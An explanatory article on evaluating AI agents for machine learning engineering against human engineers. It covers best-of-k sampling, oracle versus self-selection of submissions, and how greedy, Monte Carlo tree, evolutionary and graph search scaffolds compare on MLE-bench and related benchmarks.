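# Best-of-k sampling and tree search in comparisons of AI agents with human machine learning engineers

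## What the scores measure and how repeated attempts enter them

Machine learning engineering is the work of getting a computer to make good predictions from data. An engineer cleans the data, picks a model, trains it, checks how well it predicts and usually starts over several times. AI agents, here meaning language models that write and run code for hours without help, can do this work too, and researchers grade them on tasks that people have also attempted. Researchers often report the results as a comparison with those people, such as the percentage of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal, or whether it scored higher than an expert did in eight hours.

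The medal rate depends heavily on the number of tries. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI language model, inside AIDE, a program that repeatedly prompts the model to improve its code. With one try at each competition, the agent earned a medal in 16.9% of them. With eight tries at the same competitions, the same agent earned at least one medal in 34.1%. GPT-4o, a weaker OpenAI model, went from 8.7% with one try to 17.0% with six, about the same as o1-preview with one.

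Both figures for o1-preview are correct. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, point out that single-attempt and best-of-several results are useful for different practical questions. The single-attempt score of 16.9% is relevant to someone who wants to hand over one job and use whatever comes back. The best-of-eight score of 34.1% is relevant to someone who can pay for eight runs and can also identify the best result, which is harder than it sounds.

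### The tasks

A machine learning engineering task consists of a dataset, a metric that scores predictions, a time limit and a computer to work on. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), which describes the program of that name, uses a task about bicycle hire. The contestant receives hourly rental counts, with weather and holidays, for the first 19 days of each month over two years, and has to predict the hourly counts for the remaining days. The metric, root mean squared logarithmic error, measures roughly by what factor the predictions miss. The contestant submits a CSV file, a plain table with one predicted count per hour.

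Chan and colleagues built MLE-bench from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. The agent has 24 hours per competition on a machine with one Nvidia A10 graphics processor. A local program grades the agent's CSV file and ranks the score against the human contestants' leaderboard. The main metric is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal. Bronze requires a finish in the top 10% in a competition with a thousand teams or more, and in the top 40% in one with fewer than 250.

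Some papers use the percentile, the share of human leaderboard entries that a submission beats. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) compute it in *AIRA2* as 100 × (N − R)/(N − 1) for a submission ranked R among N entries. On the bicycle task AIDE ranked 262nd of 3,243 teams, a percentile of about 92. The percentile also shows progress that earns no medal, such as an agent's climb from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard competition.

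RE-Bench, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, has seven research engineering tasks, including speeding up a low-level program for a graphics processor and training the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, so an agent's score can be compared with those of people who worked on the same task under a time limit. RE-Bench scores are continuous and have no medal threshold, although a researcher can set one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) counts an agent as successful on a RE-Bench task if it reaches the average score of the experts who spent seven to nine hours on it.

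### Training, validation and hidden test data

A model can score well on the rows it trained on by memorising them. Engineers therefore keep some of the data out of training, called the validation data, and measure how well the model does on it. They use the validation score to decide which changes to keep, but after many such decisions it is no longer a fair estimate of how the model does on new rows. If an agent writes a hundred programs of about equal quality, one will still have the highest validation score, through luck with those particular rows. A fair grade therefore needs hidden test data, which are further rows that had no influence on any decision.

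Before their agent, AIDE, started, Jiang and colleagues split a competition's training data into a part for the agent and a separate test set. AIDE received the test inputs without the answers and had to write predictions for them. It then set aside some of its own part as a validation set and scored every program it wrote on that set. MLE-bench works in much the same way. Kaggle often withholds the test answers even after a competition has ended, and in those cases Chan and colleagues held out part of the public training data, normally a tenth, as a new test set. An agent can check with a server whether its file has a valid format, but the server returns no score.

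Researchers often use the same validation data to guide the search and to pick the final submission. Hambardzumyan and colleagues separated the two uses, training on 80% of the labelled rows, guiding the search with another 10%, and keeping the last 10% for the final choice. A separate program calculated the scores that guided the search, and the agents saw those scores but never the answers. When agents graded themselves, the researchers saw bugs in an agent's evaluation code produce perfect validation scores regardless of the data, which spoiled the rest of the search.

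Many of the problems with repeated attempts arise from this division between validation and test scores. An agent can compute as many validation scores as it has time for and keep the program with the best one, but it cannot select by test score because it never receives any. A researcher who holds the test answers can select that way afterwards, and results tables do not always show whether the agent or the researcher made the selection.

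### Four attempts at one task

In an invented example, an agent gets photographs of leaves and must sort the healthy leaves from the diseased ones. The metric is accuracy, and 90% on the hidden test data would have earned a bronze medal.

An attempt is one run from the task's starting state to a submission (for a person, one sitting). Papers often vary two components of an agent's attempt separately. The backbone is the language model, and the scaffold, which some papers call a harness, is the program that prompts the model, runs the code and determines what happens next. A score reflects both the model and the scaffold. In the tests by Chan and colleagues, GPT-4o earned medals in 8.7% of competitions with the AIDE scaffold, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. AIDE did better partly because it kept prompting the model until the 24 hours were up or it had 500 programs, while OpenHands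 and MLAB tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes.

Each of those programs, together with its score, is a node. The scaffold makes new nodes with operators, such as drafting a fresh program or debugging a broken one, and a search policy decides which node to work on next. So an attempt at the leaf task might contain forty nodes, and the scaffold submits the one with the highest validation score. Suppose the agent makes four attempts, and each ends with a submission like this:

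| Attempt | Validation accuracy | Hidden test accuracy | Bronze medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 87% | no |
| 2 | 94% | 89% | no |
| 3 | 92% | 91% | yes |
| 4 | 88% | 85% | no |

A single attempt scores 88% on average and wins a medal one time in four. Best-of-k means making k independent attempts, here four, and keeping the best, so the result depends on how the best is chosen. Under self-selection, the agent submits the attempt with the highest validation score. This is attempt 2, which scores 89% on the test data and wins no medal. Under oracle selection, the researcher reports the attempt with the highest hidden test score. This is attempt 3, which scores 91% and wins a medal, but a real contestant could not have known to submit it. The difference between the two results, called the selection gap, is two percentage points here, and the medal threshold falls between the two scores.

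Two common statistics use the best of several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes a fixed threshold, such as a medal, and score@k is the expected best score among k attempts. If both use the hidden test scores, these four attempts count as a success for pass@4 and give a score@4 of 91%, even though the agent would not have earned a medal if it had chosen which attempt to submit without seeing those scores.

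### What "many attempts" can mean

Papers use similar words for procedures that differ in what they cost and in what they show.

Independent attempts each start from scratch, with nothing learned in one carried over to the next. The o1-preview result used eight 24-hour attempts, for a total time budget of 192 hours per competition. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) instead fit all the separate sessions of its "best-of-N" condition, each limited to six hours, into one 24-hour budget and submitted the solution with the best validation score. In the "best-of-K" condition of Hambardzumyan and colleagues, eight graphics processors generated fresh solutions in parallel, and K was the number they finished in the time allowed. Readers cannot tell from the label alone whether the extra attempts came with extra hours, extra hardware or neither.

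In one long search, information carries over from one program to the next because the scaffold builds new programs on old ones. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o in AIDE 100 hours per competition instead of 24, and the medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. They also graded the agent's current best program every hour. The number of medals sometimes fell from one hour to the next, which they attributed to AIDE's imperfect way of choosing its "best" program. Pass@k cannot fall as k grows, because an extra attempt cannot undo an earlier success. It is therefore risky to compare the 11.8% with the 17.0% that GPT-4o reached with six separate attempts. Those attempts took up to 144 hours in total, and pass@6 does not require choosing among them.

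A long search usually appears in a results table as one attempt. This is accurate by the definition above, but the reported result may come from the best of several hundred programs, chosen by validation score.

The pass@k estimator in MLE-bench comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which interprets pass@k as the result of having an oracle pick the best of k samples. On 164 short programming problems, a version of the paper's Codex model solved 37.7% with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability, they solved 44.5%. Repeated sampling therefore gained about 40 percentage points with an oracle and about 7 without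 one.

Choosing the best attempt is easier in machine learning tasks, because a validation score is a much better guide than a model's confidence in its own code, but some performance is still lost. In the experiments of Brilliantov and colleagues, the self-selected result of independent attempts scored 6.8 percentile points below the oracle's choice. The gap was 1.9 points for one continuous session of the same total length, and they suspect that the session benefited from using the same validation procedure throughout. The 34.1% for o1-preview is also an oracle figure. If the agent had been required to choose one of its eight submissions, it would have earned medals in at most that share of competitions, and probably in fewer.

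Results from 2026 are much higher than these, but the same distinctions apply. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 57 of the 75 MLE-bench competitions, or 76.0%, from one run per competition. That is more than twice o1-preview's rate with eight runs. However, each run lasted 48 hours, double the usual limit, and a single run doesn't show how much the figure would vary on a repeat or how much further attempts would add. Further attempts would raise the score only if the agent won medals in different competitions from run to run, in which case the gain could be large.

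### Questions to put to a score

Suppose someone announces that the agent in the leaf example beats a human engineer who scored 90% in one sitting. With oracle selection the claim holds, 91 to 90. With self-selection it fails, and the average single attempt is further behind still. To judge a claim like this, a reader needs answers to the following:

1. How did the scaffold organise the attempts: as independent samples, or as a search in which later programs build on earlier ones?
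2. Did the search structure improve the result, or would a plain session with the same backbone and the same hours have done as well?
3. How much of the score comes from k, and what would it be at k = 1?
4. Who chose the submission, and on which data?
5. What does the human figure consist of? It can itself be a best-of-k: the 32-hour human result in RE-Bench is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, as Zhang and colleagues note.
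6. Did the agent and the people have comparable time, hardware, feedback and chances to try again?
7. If the agent wins a fair comparison, what follows for automated research at scale, where, as Chan and colleagues caution, there may be no clear problem statement and finding the dataset and the metric is part of the work?

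## Organising the attempts: independent samples, greedy search and tree search

After each training run, a scaffold has to choose between drafting a new program, repairing a broken one and building on one that worked. Independent sampling, greedy search and tree search differ in how they make this choice and in how much one program can benefit from the others.

### Independent samples

In independent sampling, the scaffold gives the model the task description, the model writes a program, and the scaffold runs it and records the validation score. The scaffold then clears the model's context and starts again with the same description. After k rounds it submits the program with the best validation score. A sample can be a single program or a whole 24-hour attempt that includes its own search, as in the eight o1-preview attempts on MLE-bench.

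The samples differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When the temperature is near zero, the model writes almost the same program every time, so extra samples add little.

Independent sampling is the easiest procedure to run on many machines, since no sample has to wait for another, and a bad decision in one sample cannot affect the others. But the model can repeat its mistakes. If it tends to misread the date column in the bicycle task, it is as likely to do so in the tenth sample as in the first, even if it found and fixed the error in the second. The tenth sample is on average no better than the first, although the best score so far can rise as more samples are drawn.

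### Greedy search in AIDE

Jiang and colleagues treat machine learning engineering as an optimisation problem: among all possible programs, find the one with the highest validation score. AIDE stores every program it has written in a tree. The root is an empty program, and a line connects each node to the one it came from. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty tree and take the empty program as the base.
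2. Summarise the tree so far. The summary contains scores, settings and debugging hints but leaves out the full logs, which keeps the prompt short.
3. Give the model the base program and the summary, and ask for a new program.
4. Run the new program. A language model reads the printed output and extracts the validation score, or marks the program as broken.
5. Add the new program and its score to the tree, connected to its base.
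6. Use the search policy to pick the next base.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the budget runs out, then return the program with the best validation score.

The search policy in step 6 is a fixed rule. If AIDE has fewer first drafts than desired, it goes back to the empty root and the model drafts another. If it has enough drafts but one of its programs is broken, the model debugs that program, up to a limit on repeated repairs. Otherwise, the model improves the working program with the highest validation score, which makes the search greedy.

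Each of the three operators has its own prompt. For a draft, the model outlines a short plan and writes a single Python file that carries it out. For debugging, it receives the error message and has to fix the fault without changing the approach. For an improvement, it may make exactly one change, such as using a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training), so that any difference in score measures the effect of that change.

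On the bicycle task, the first draft might be a simple linear formula and the second a collection of decision trees. If the decision trees score better, AIDE prompts for one change to them, perhaps a new column marking rush hour. If the score rises, the next change builds on the new version. If it falls, AIDE returns to the old version and prompts for a different change. Either way, it never builds on the linear formula, because the best score so far never goes down.

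The search can get stuck at a local optimum, a program that no single small change improves although a very different program would do better. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this happened on RE-Bench. AIDE with o1-preview was ahead of the human experts for the first six hours because it could test ideas faster, but the experts eventually caught up. When the task was to build an agent for programming contests, AIDE tended to repeat local patches and found no new strategies. It did much better at speeding up a program for a graphics processor, where the score is a reliable guide, and beat all nine experts, who had up to 64 hours.

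### A general form for search procedures

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe procedures like these with five components:

- **Fitness function:** a number, normally between 0 and 1, that estimates how good a node is.
- **Selection policy:** their name for the search policy, which may pick several nodes at once.
- **Operators:** in AIDE, draft, debug and improve.
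- **Operator policy:** the rule that determines which operator to apply to the selected nodes.
- **Stopping rule:** a limit on time or on the number of nodes, or a target score.

In their version of AIDE, the fitness function is the average score from five-fold cross-validation. The program splits the training rows into five parts and trains five times, each time holding out a different part for scoring. This gives a steadier estimate than a single split, but every node needs five rounds of training. The selection policy is greedy, except that AIDE repairs broken programs first. Independent sampling fits the same scheme, with a selection policy that always returns the empty root and draft as the only operator.

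The scheme lets researchers change one component and keep the others fixed. Published agents usually differ in several components at once, so researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which component caused a difference in performance.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search comes from programs that play board games. Those programs judged a position by playing random games from it to the end, hence the reference to the casino. Toledo and colleagues leave out the random games and use the validation score of each program directly. One round of their search has four steps:

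1. **Selection.** Start at the root and move to the child with the highest UCT value. Repeat until reaching a leaf, a node with no children.
2. **Expansion.** Apply an operator to the leaf several times, five in their experiments, to make several children. Broken children go through debugging until they run, or until the scaffold has spent ten nodes or twelve hours on the repair.
3. **Evaluation.** Run each child and record its validation score.
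4. **Backup.** Update the visit count and average score of every node between the new child and the root.

UCT stands for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". For a node v with parent u, the formula is:

UCT(v) = Q(v) + c × √( ln N(u) / (N(v) + ε) )

Q(v) is the average validation score of v and all programs descended from it. N(v), usually called the visit count, is the number of scores in that average, and N(u) is the same count for v's parent, u. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, ln is the natural logarithm, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

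The first term favours branches that have scored well. The second is a bonus for branches that have rarely been visited. It shrinks as v receives visits, grows slowly as v's siblings receive them, and disappears when c is zero. Toledo and colleagues normally set c to 0.25 and rescaled the validation scores so that the worst seen so far counted as 0 and the best as 1. Without rescaling, the same c would give the bonus a different relative weight for accuracy, which cannot exceed 1, than for an error measured in thousands of dollars.

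When a new score F arrives, the backup step adds 1 to N(u) for each node u on the path, then adds (F − Q(u)) / N(u) to Q(u). This keeps Q(u) equal to the average without storing old scores.

### A small tree worked by hand

Suppose an agent working on the leaf task has written three drafts, A, B and C, and then three improved versions of A. To keep the tree small, each expansion in this example makes three children instead of five.

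| Node | Made from | Validation accuracy | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | root | 86% | 0.6 |
| B | root | 84% | 0.4 |
| C | root | 82% | 0.2 |
| A1 | A | 80% | 0.0 |
| A2 | A | 85% | 0.5 |
| A3 | A | 90% | 1.0 |

Greedy search and UCT could both have built this tree. Both would have worked on A first because it was the best draft, and greedy search would have stayed with A after the disappointing scores of A1 and A2. The two methods make different choices at the next step.

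Greedy search improves A3, which has the highest validation score. UCT starts at the root, which has six visits, and compares the three drafts. A's average covers A and its three children: (0.6 + 0.0 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.525. B and C have no children, so their averages are their own scores.

| Draft | Average Q | Visits N | Bonus with c = 0.25 | UCT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.525 | 4 | 0.167 | 0.692 |
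| B | 0.400 | 1 | 0.335 | 0.735 |
| C | 0.200 | 1 | 0.335 | 0.535 |

UCT therefore expands B. A has the better average, but the search has visited A's branch four times and B only once. If c were below about 0.19, the bonus would be too small to overcome A's lead, and UCT would move to A and then to A3, as greedy search does.

Suppose the three children of B reach 85%, 83% and 87%. B's average rises to 0.475, but its bonus falls because it now has four visits, and its UCT value drops to 0.660. A is at 0.710 and C at 0.571. UCT now selects A and then A3, so it reaches the same program as greedy search, but three training runs later because it checked B first. If one of those three runs had scored 93%, checking B would have been worthwhile, and greedy search would have missed that program.

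The example also shows that averaging can hide a good program. A3 is the best program in the tree, but its branch has a mediocre average because A1 did badly. Some later scaffolds avoid this by giving UCT a reward for progress instead of the score. In *ML-Master* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a broken program earns −1, and a working one earns one point each for setting a new best score, fixing its parent's fault and completing a series of improvements. The size of an improvement does not affect the reward. The scaffold also abandons a node after more than three attempted improvements with almost no gain, and it searches three branches in parallel.

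ML-Master won medals in 29.3% of the MLE-bench competitions in 12 hours, compared with 14.7% for a single run of AIDE with the same backbone, DeepSeek-R1. But Liu and colleagues changed both the search method and which earlier results the model sees while it reasons, and they did not test the two changes separately, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of tree search alone.

### Evolutionary search

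Evolutionary search keeps a fixed-size population of programs. In the version by Toledo and colleagues, each program's chance of becoming a parent is its rescaled score divided by the sum of the population's rescaled scores. If the six leaf programs were the population, the sum would be 2.7, and the chances of selection would be 37% for A3, 22% for A, 19% for A2, 15% for B, 7% for C and zero for A1.

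The scaffold then applies one of two operators, each chosen with a fixed probability. Improve changes one parent, as in AIDE. Crossover gives the model the code of two parents and asks it to plan how to combine them, then write a new program. The new program might take the image preparation from A3 and the neural network from B. The new programs replace the weakest members of the population.

Crossover can combine good ideas from separate lines of work, which neither AIDE nor ordinary tree search does. But two good ideas do not always work well together, and replacement removes programs that are slow to improve. C might have become the best program after four or five changes, but it is next to be removed after A1.

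### How much the search policy mattered

Toledo and colleagues compared the procedures on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, the easier part of the benchmark. Each attempt had 24 hours and one Nvidia H200 graphics processor, and any single program could run for at most four hours. With DeepSeek-R1 as the backbone, they ran each agent 20 times per competition, for a total of 440 attempts per agent. The medal rates are for single attempts in which the agent selected its own final submission.

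They first kept AIDE's operators and changed only the search policy. Monte Carlo tree search did about as well as greedy search with c set to 0, 0.25 or 0.75, and evolutionary search was no better. Removing the summary of earlier programs also made almost no difference. They concluded that the operators were the bottleneck. This makes sense if the model proposes similar small edits whichever program it receives, because the choice of program then hardly matters.

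Next they rewrote the operators in three ways. They now prompted the model for simple ideas at first and more complex ones after a node had several children. When drafting or improving, the model received only the earlier attempts that started from the same parent, which pushed it towards something different. When debugging, it received the whole history of that repair. The prompts also encouraged longer reasoning, and the model wrote about twice as much text per step.

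| Agent | Backbone | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, as Chan and colleagues reported it | o1-preview | 35.2% |
| AIDE, run in AIRA-dojo | o1-preview | 45.9% |
| AIDE, run in AIRA-dojo | DeepSeek-R1 | 39.8% |
| Greedy search with the new operators | DeepSeek-R1 | 45.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search with the new operators | DeepSeek-R1 | 47% |

The new operators raised greedy search's medal rate by 5.7 percentage points. Replacing greedy search with tree search added about 1.5 more, or roughly seven medals in 440 attempts. However, greedy search won slightly more gold medals with DeepSeek-R1, and the two had similar overall medal rates with OpenAI's o3.

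The largest difference in the table comes from the setup in which the agent ran, not from its search method. AIDE with o1-preview gained 10.7 points when Toledo and colleagues ran it in AIRA-dojo, the software environment they built for their agents. They attribute the gain to the environment, but the hardware also differed, since Chan and colleagues had used a weaker A10 processor. Either way, a researcher who compared a new agent in AIRA-dojo with the published AIDE score would have seen a gain of about ten points even if the new agent were no better than AIDE.

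Luck can also change the agents' ranking. Toledo and colleagues simulated fewer attempts per competition and found that the rankings could shift dramatically. They recommend at least 10 attempts per competition and preferably 20. The minimum in MLE-bench's own guidelines is three.

### What speaks for each procedure

The time each program takes to run limits how much search is possible. If every program takes four hours, a 24-hour attempt can run only six. Tree search with five children per expansion would use five of them on first drafts, leaving only one for further search. If programs take ten minutes, the same attempt can run 144, and the choice of which node to expand can matter. More hardware helps only if the scaffold can use it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues identify running one experiment at a time on one processor as a bottleneck, and they let several processors work on different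 programs without waiting for each other.

More time does not necessarily favour tree search. In experiments by Toledo and colleagues, greedy search and tree search with the new operators differed noticeably in performance at three hours. By ten hours all the agents performed about equally well, and they separated again only after 19 hours. In a further 90-hour experiment, with ten attempts per competition, the two policies improved at a similar pace until about hour 50. The medal rate of tree search then began to fall, while that of greedy search rose to about 53% before it fell too. Validation scores kept rising throughout, so the agents were choosing programs that only looked better. An evaluator who stopped at 24 hours would have preferred a different policy from one who stopped at 70.

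The type of task may be a better guide. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks. All six used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, and each could test 100 programs per run. A simple greedy agent almost matched the best tree search, while an agent using UCT came last. Greedy search did well on tasks where many small changes raised the score, but it stalled where most changes did nothing. Agents that kept several lines of work open tended to do better on those tasks. A seventh agent, which began greedily and branched out only when progress stopped, beat all six, though Zou and colleagues present this as an initial test.

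Zou and colleagues found no significant association between the variety of an agent's programs and its final score. The usual argument for branching out is that it increases diversity, so the evidence for branching is weaker than one might expect. The evolutionary agent tried the greatest variety of solutions for its number of steps but stayed closest to the starting program. The agents that did well moved far from it in a consistent direction. These are correlations across six agents, so they do not show that adding variety to a particular agent would be useless.

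A bug that produces a perfect validation score harms each policy differently. Greedy search will build on the faulty program for the rest of the attempt, because no other program can score higher. UCT will eventually try other branches, but the false score raises the average of the faulty program's whole branch, so the search keeps returning to it. With independent samples, the error doesn't affect the other programs, although the scaffold may still submit the faulty one.

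The effect of the search strategy can also depend on the backbone. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the strategy had very little effect when each node came from a coding agent that could test and revise its own code.

### Graph search and predicted results

Two systems from 2026 address the main weaknesses of tree search: branches cannot share information, and every node needs a training run.

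*MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns the tree into a graph. A new program still has one parent, but it can also draw on other programs, which the graph records as extra connections. After three steps without progress in a branch, the model reviews that branch's recent history. Later in the search, it can also look at the best programs from other branches. After six steps without a new overall best, it combines ideas from several branches into a fresh starting point. In a competition to identify birds from sound recordings, for example, the model took a better way of penalising errors during training from one branch and used it in another that had stalled.

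The search also becomes greedier with time. UCT selects every node for the first half of the attempt. Its share of selections then falls to 20%, and the rest of the time the scaffold picks one of the three best programs found so far, favouring the best. Du and colleagues found that ordinary tree search spread its effort over about 4.3 branches throughout the attempt, while MLEvolve narrowed from 4.8 to 2.8.

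Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, MLEvolve won medals in 65.3% of the 75 competitions in 12 hours. When Du and colleagues replaced its graph search with ordinary tree search on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, the medal rate fell from 81.8% to 68.2%. The difference is three competitions (18 against 15) and could be partly luck, given how much results vary between attempts. In a test on nine competitions, the full system won six medals, compared with three when the model could not review the history of its own branch and five when it could not look at other branches. So most of the benefit may come from better use of a branch's own past, which does not require a graph.

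In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid some of the training runs. They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter language model on the code and output of about 500,000 programs that agents had already run. The model predicts a new program's error messages, training log and validation score. AIDE can then write four candidates at each step, compare the predictions and run only the most promising one. The predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of programs the model had not seen.

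Ko and colleagues tested five ways of using the predictions, on 17 competitions with three attempts each. Plain AIDE reached an average percentile of 45.4. Choosing the candidate with the best predicted score reached 50.2, and adding a bonus for uncertain predictions, similar to the one in UCT, reached 52.1. All five methods averaged higher than plain AIDE, but only the one with the bonus did so by more than twice the standard error. In a second set of runs, the scaffold also skipped the real run when the model's confidence in its prediction was high. This cut execution time by 30% to 40%, and the percentile changed by between −0.9 and +4.7 points.

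The savings depend on having a large archive of past runs from the same competitions, which plain AIDE did not have. On three competitions absent from the training data, the share of correct predictions dropped to 53.3%. The model was also worst at predicting which programs would run out of time, and those waste the most computing time when run by mistake.

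## Checking whether the search structure still earns its cost

A search tree takes work to build and computing time to run. It is worth using only if the agent does better with it than with a simpler scaffold, given the same model, hardware and hours. Three groups of researchers tested this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict.

### How to test a scaffold

A researcher can measure what a scaffold contributes by running it and a simpler one on the same competitions, with the same backbone, hardware and time limit. Each scaffold also needs several runs per competition. Brilliantov and colleagues gave every run 24 hours and one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, and had the resources for three or four runs per competition.

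They paired the results by task. For each competition they subtracted scaffold B's average score from scaffold A's, and then they averaged these differences over all the competitions:

D = (1/T) × Σ (Āₜ − B̄ₜ)

T is the number of competitions, and Āₜ and B̄ₜ are the average scores of A and B in competition t. To estimate how much D varies by chance, the researchers repeatedly drew random sets of runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculated D for each set. The middle 95% of these values form the 95% interval. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs.

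Checking only whether the separate intervals of two scaffolds overlap can miss a significant difference. In one of the comparisons below, the average percentiles were 69.3 (interval 66.7 to 71.8) and 64.7 (62.0 to 67.4). These intervals overlap slightly, but the paired difference of 4.6 points is significant because its interval, 1.0 to 8.4, excludes zero. The method resamples the runs but keeps the same competitions, so the interval doesn't reflect uncertainty about how the scaffolds would compare on other tasks.

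Public leaderboards don't isolate the effect of search structure, because entries also differ in model and hardware. The MLE-bench entries that Hambardzumyan and colleagues list as rivals used Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek models and ran on one or two processors. Few teams make more than three runs, and the margin between two entries can be smaller than the spread between runs of one entry. The MLE-bench leaderboard also uses faulty versions of some competitions. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four, and in three of those the agent could have found test answers in the files it originally received.

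Changing the backbone alone can more than double a scaffold's score. On the same 30 competitions, with the same hardware and hours, MLEvolve won medals in 22.2% of runs with Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model, and in 50.0% with Kimi K3, a much larger one. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports medals in 70.22% of runs on all 75 competitions with its scaffold of the same name. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran that scaffold on their 30 competitions, it won medals in 24.4% of runs with GLM 5.2 and 34.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. These figures don't contradict the 70.22%, because the competitions differ, but readers can't tell from the 70.22% alone how much the scaffold's design contributed.

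### Four ways to arrange coding sessions

In most of the tree searches described so far, the model wrote a program in one reply and the scaffold ran it. In the search by Brilliantov and colleagues, each node came from a coding session of up to six hours, in which the model could open files, run commands and react to the output. The model ran small tests and one full training run, then produced a program, a submission, a validation score and a written account of the design. Letting the model work this way had a larger effect than anything else they tried.

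They then arranged the sessions in four ways:

- **Chain:** each session continues from the most recent program.
- **Greedy:** each session continues from the program with the best validation score.
- **UCB1:** each session continues from the program that a relative of UCT selects.
- **Best-of-N:** each session starts from scratch.

Except in best-of-N, the model received the earlier program and its written design, and decided whether to refine the approach or replace it.

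Their UCB1 rule gives each program n the value

R(n) = rank(n) / (V − 1) + 0.75 × √( ln(V + 1) / (C(n) + 1) )

V is the number of programs in the tree and C(n) is the number of n's children. Ranks run from 0 (the worst score) to V − 1 (the best), and a program takes the rank of its best descendant if that is higher than its own. Using the best descendant avoids the problem with averages in the leaf example. On that tree, this rule gives A3 a value of 2.05 and the runner-up, A2, 1.65. It therefore selects A3 directly, as greedy search does, while UCT went to B.

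UCB1 always selects the best program if it has no children, because both terms of its score are then at their maximum. It can differ from greedy search only after an attempt to improve the best program has failed. Sessions can last up to six hours, so a day may include as few as four, which gave the two strategies little opportunity to diverge.

With GLM 5.2 on 29 competitions, the average percentiles were 64.2 for best-of-N, 64.7 for chain, 66.2 for greedy and 66.9 for UCB1. The largest gap, between UCB1 and best-of-N, was 2.71 points, with an interval from −1.44 to +6.60. No pair differed significantly in percentile or medal rate. These results are evidence against a large benefit from tree search, but an advantage of five or six points over independent sessions would still fit the data.

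### One long session against published scaffolds

Brilliantov and colleagues also removed the search rule. Their simplest agent, Malena, works in one session for the whole 24 hours. Whenever the model stops, the scaffold tells it how much time remains and prompts it to continue. The model has tools for registering submissions, checking the time and hardware, and running jobs in the background.

| Strategy | Malena's lead in percentile (95% interval) | Malena's lead in medal rate, in points (95% interval) |
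|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 5.1 (1.3 to 9.0) | 11.9 (5.6 to 18.6) |
| Chain | 4.6 (1.0 to 8.4) | 7.7 (1.1 to 14.8) |
| Greedy | 3.1 (−0.4 to 6.7) | 6.6 (0.5 to 12.8) |
| UCB1 | 2.4 (−1.1 to 5.9) | 6.6 (0.4 to 12.9) |

Malena still searches, but the model decides what to try next. In a competition to recognise individual whales from photographs, one run produced 80 successive versions of its code. Within the first 17, the model settled on a two-stage method that turns each photograph into a list of numbers and then looks for the closest known whale. In the remaining 63, it swapped in different neural networks, raised the image resolution or adjusted thresholds. Because the whole run used one workspace, the model could reuse its data-loading code and the networks it had already trained.

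The same researchers then compared Malena with four published scaffolds on 30 competitions. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and has separate agents test them. AiScientist works through one main conversation, with written logs and helper agents. MLEvolve is the graph search described earlier. ScienceFlow saves whole workspaces so that an agent can return to an earlier one. The table gives medal rates for the submissions that the agents selected themselves.

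| Backbone | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

With GLM 5.2, Malena beat the best rival by 15.4 points (interval 8.7 to 21.9). With Kimi K3, it tied with Arbor on medals and led by 4.3 percentile points. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor led, but not significantly.

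The exception is Gemma 4 31B, a small model. With it, MLEvolve scored 10.5 percentile points higher than Malena (interval 6.4 to 14.7), although the difference in medals was inconclusive. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that weaker models still benefit from a hand-designed workflow. That cannot be true of every such workflow, since AiScientist did about as well as Malena with the same model.

Arbor, AiScientist and MLEvolve all did better with Kimi K3 than with GLM 5.2, while Malena did about equally well with either. Malena's lead over the best rival therefore fell from 15 points with GLM 5.2 to zero with Kimi K3. These results don't fit well with the idea that scaffolds matter less as models improve.

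Malena's designers ran the comparison, so they may have tuned their own scaffold more carefully than its rivals. They did try different settings for the rivals, and one change made a large difference. On ten competitions, MLEvolve with DeepSeek V4 Flash won no medals at the model's maximum reasoning effort. At medium effort it won medals in 25% of runs, because the shorter replies left time for about 63 programs per run instead of 19. The researchers used medium effort, and their other changes to rivals' settings made no clear difference. However, they had tested variants of Malena on 29 of the 30 competitions in the comparison, which may have given it an advantage.

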